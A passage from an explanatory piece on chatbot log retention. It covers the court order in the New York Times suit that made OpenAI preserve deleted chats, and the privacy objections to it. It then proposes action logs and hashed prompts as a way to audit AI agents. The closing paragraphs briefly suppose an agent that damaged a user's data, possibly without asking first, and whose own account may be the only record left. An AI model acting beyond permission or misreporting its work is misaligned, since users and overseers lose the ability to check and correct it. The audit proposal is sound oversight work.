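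A court can also stop a company from deleting logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, and to store them separately. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored nothing.

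OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June. On 9 October 2025, the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, along with data from certain accounts the news organisations had identified. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

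OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' choices and its own privacy commitments. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and legal problems, and someone who deletes such a chat expects it to be gone. A stored chat can leak, and a court can order a company to produce it. EU data protection law generally bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

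The news organisations replied that the deleted chats might contain evidence of infringement that nobody could recover later. Similarly, if a company deletes the transcript of an agent's work before a user discovers damage from it, the agent's own account may be the only one left.

A log of the time, account, file name and result of each action would be enough to check most of the invoice report's claims about edits and deletions, without storing any customer's emails. Checking whether the agent still had the instruction to ask first would require the text the model received. A provider could delete that text after a short period but keep its SHA-256 hash, so that a user who had saved her own copy could show that nobody had altered it.
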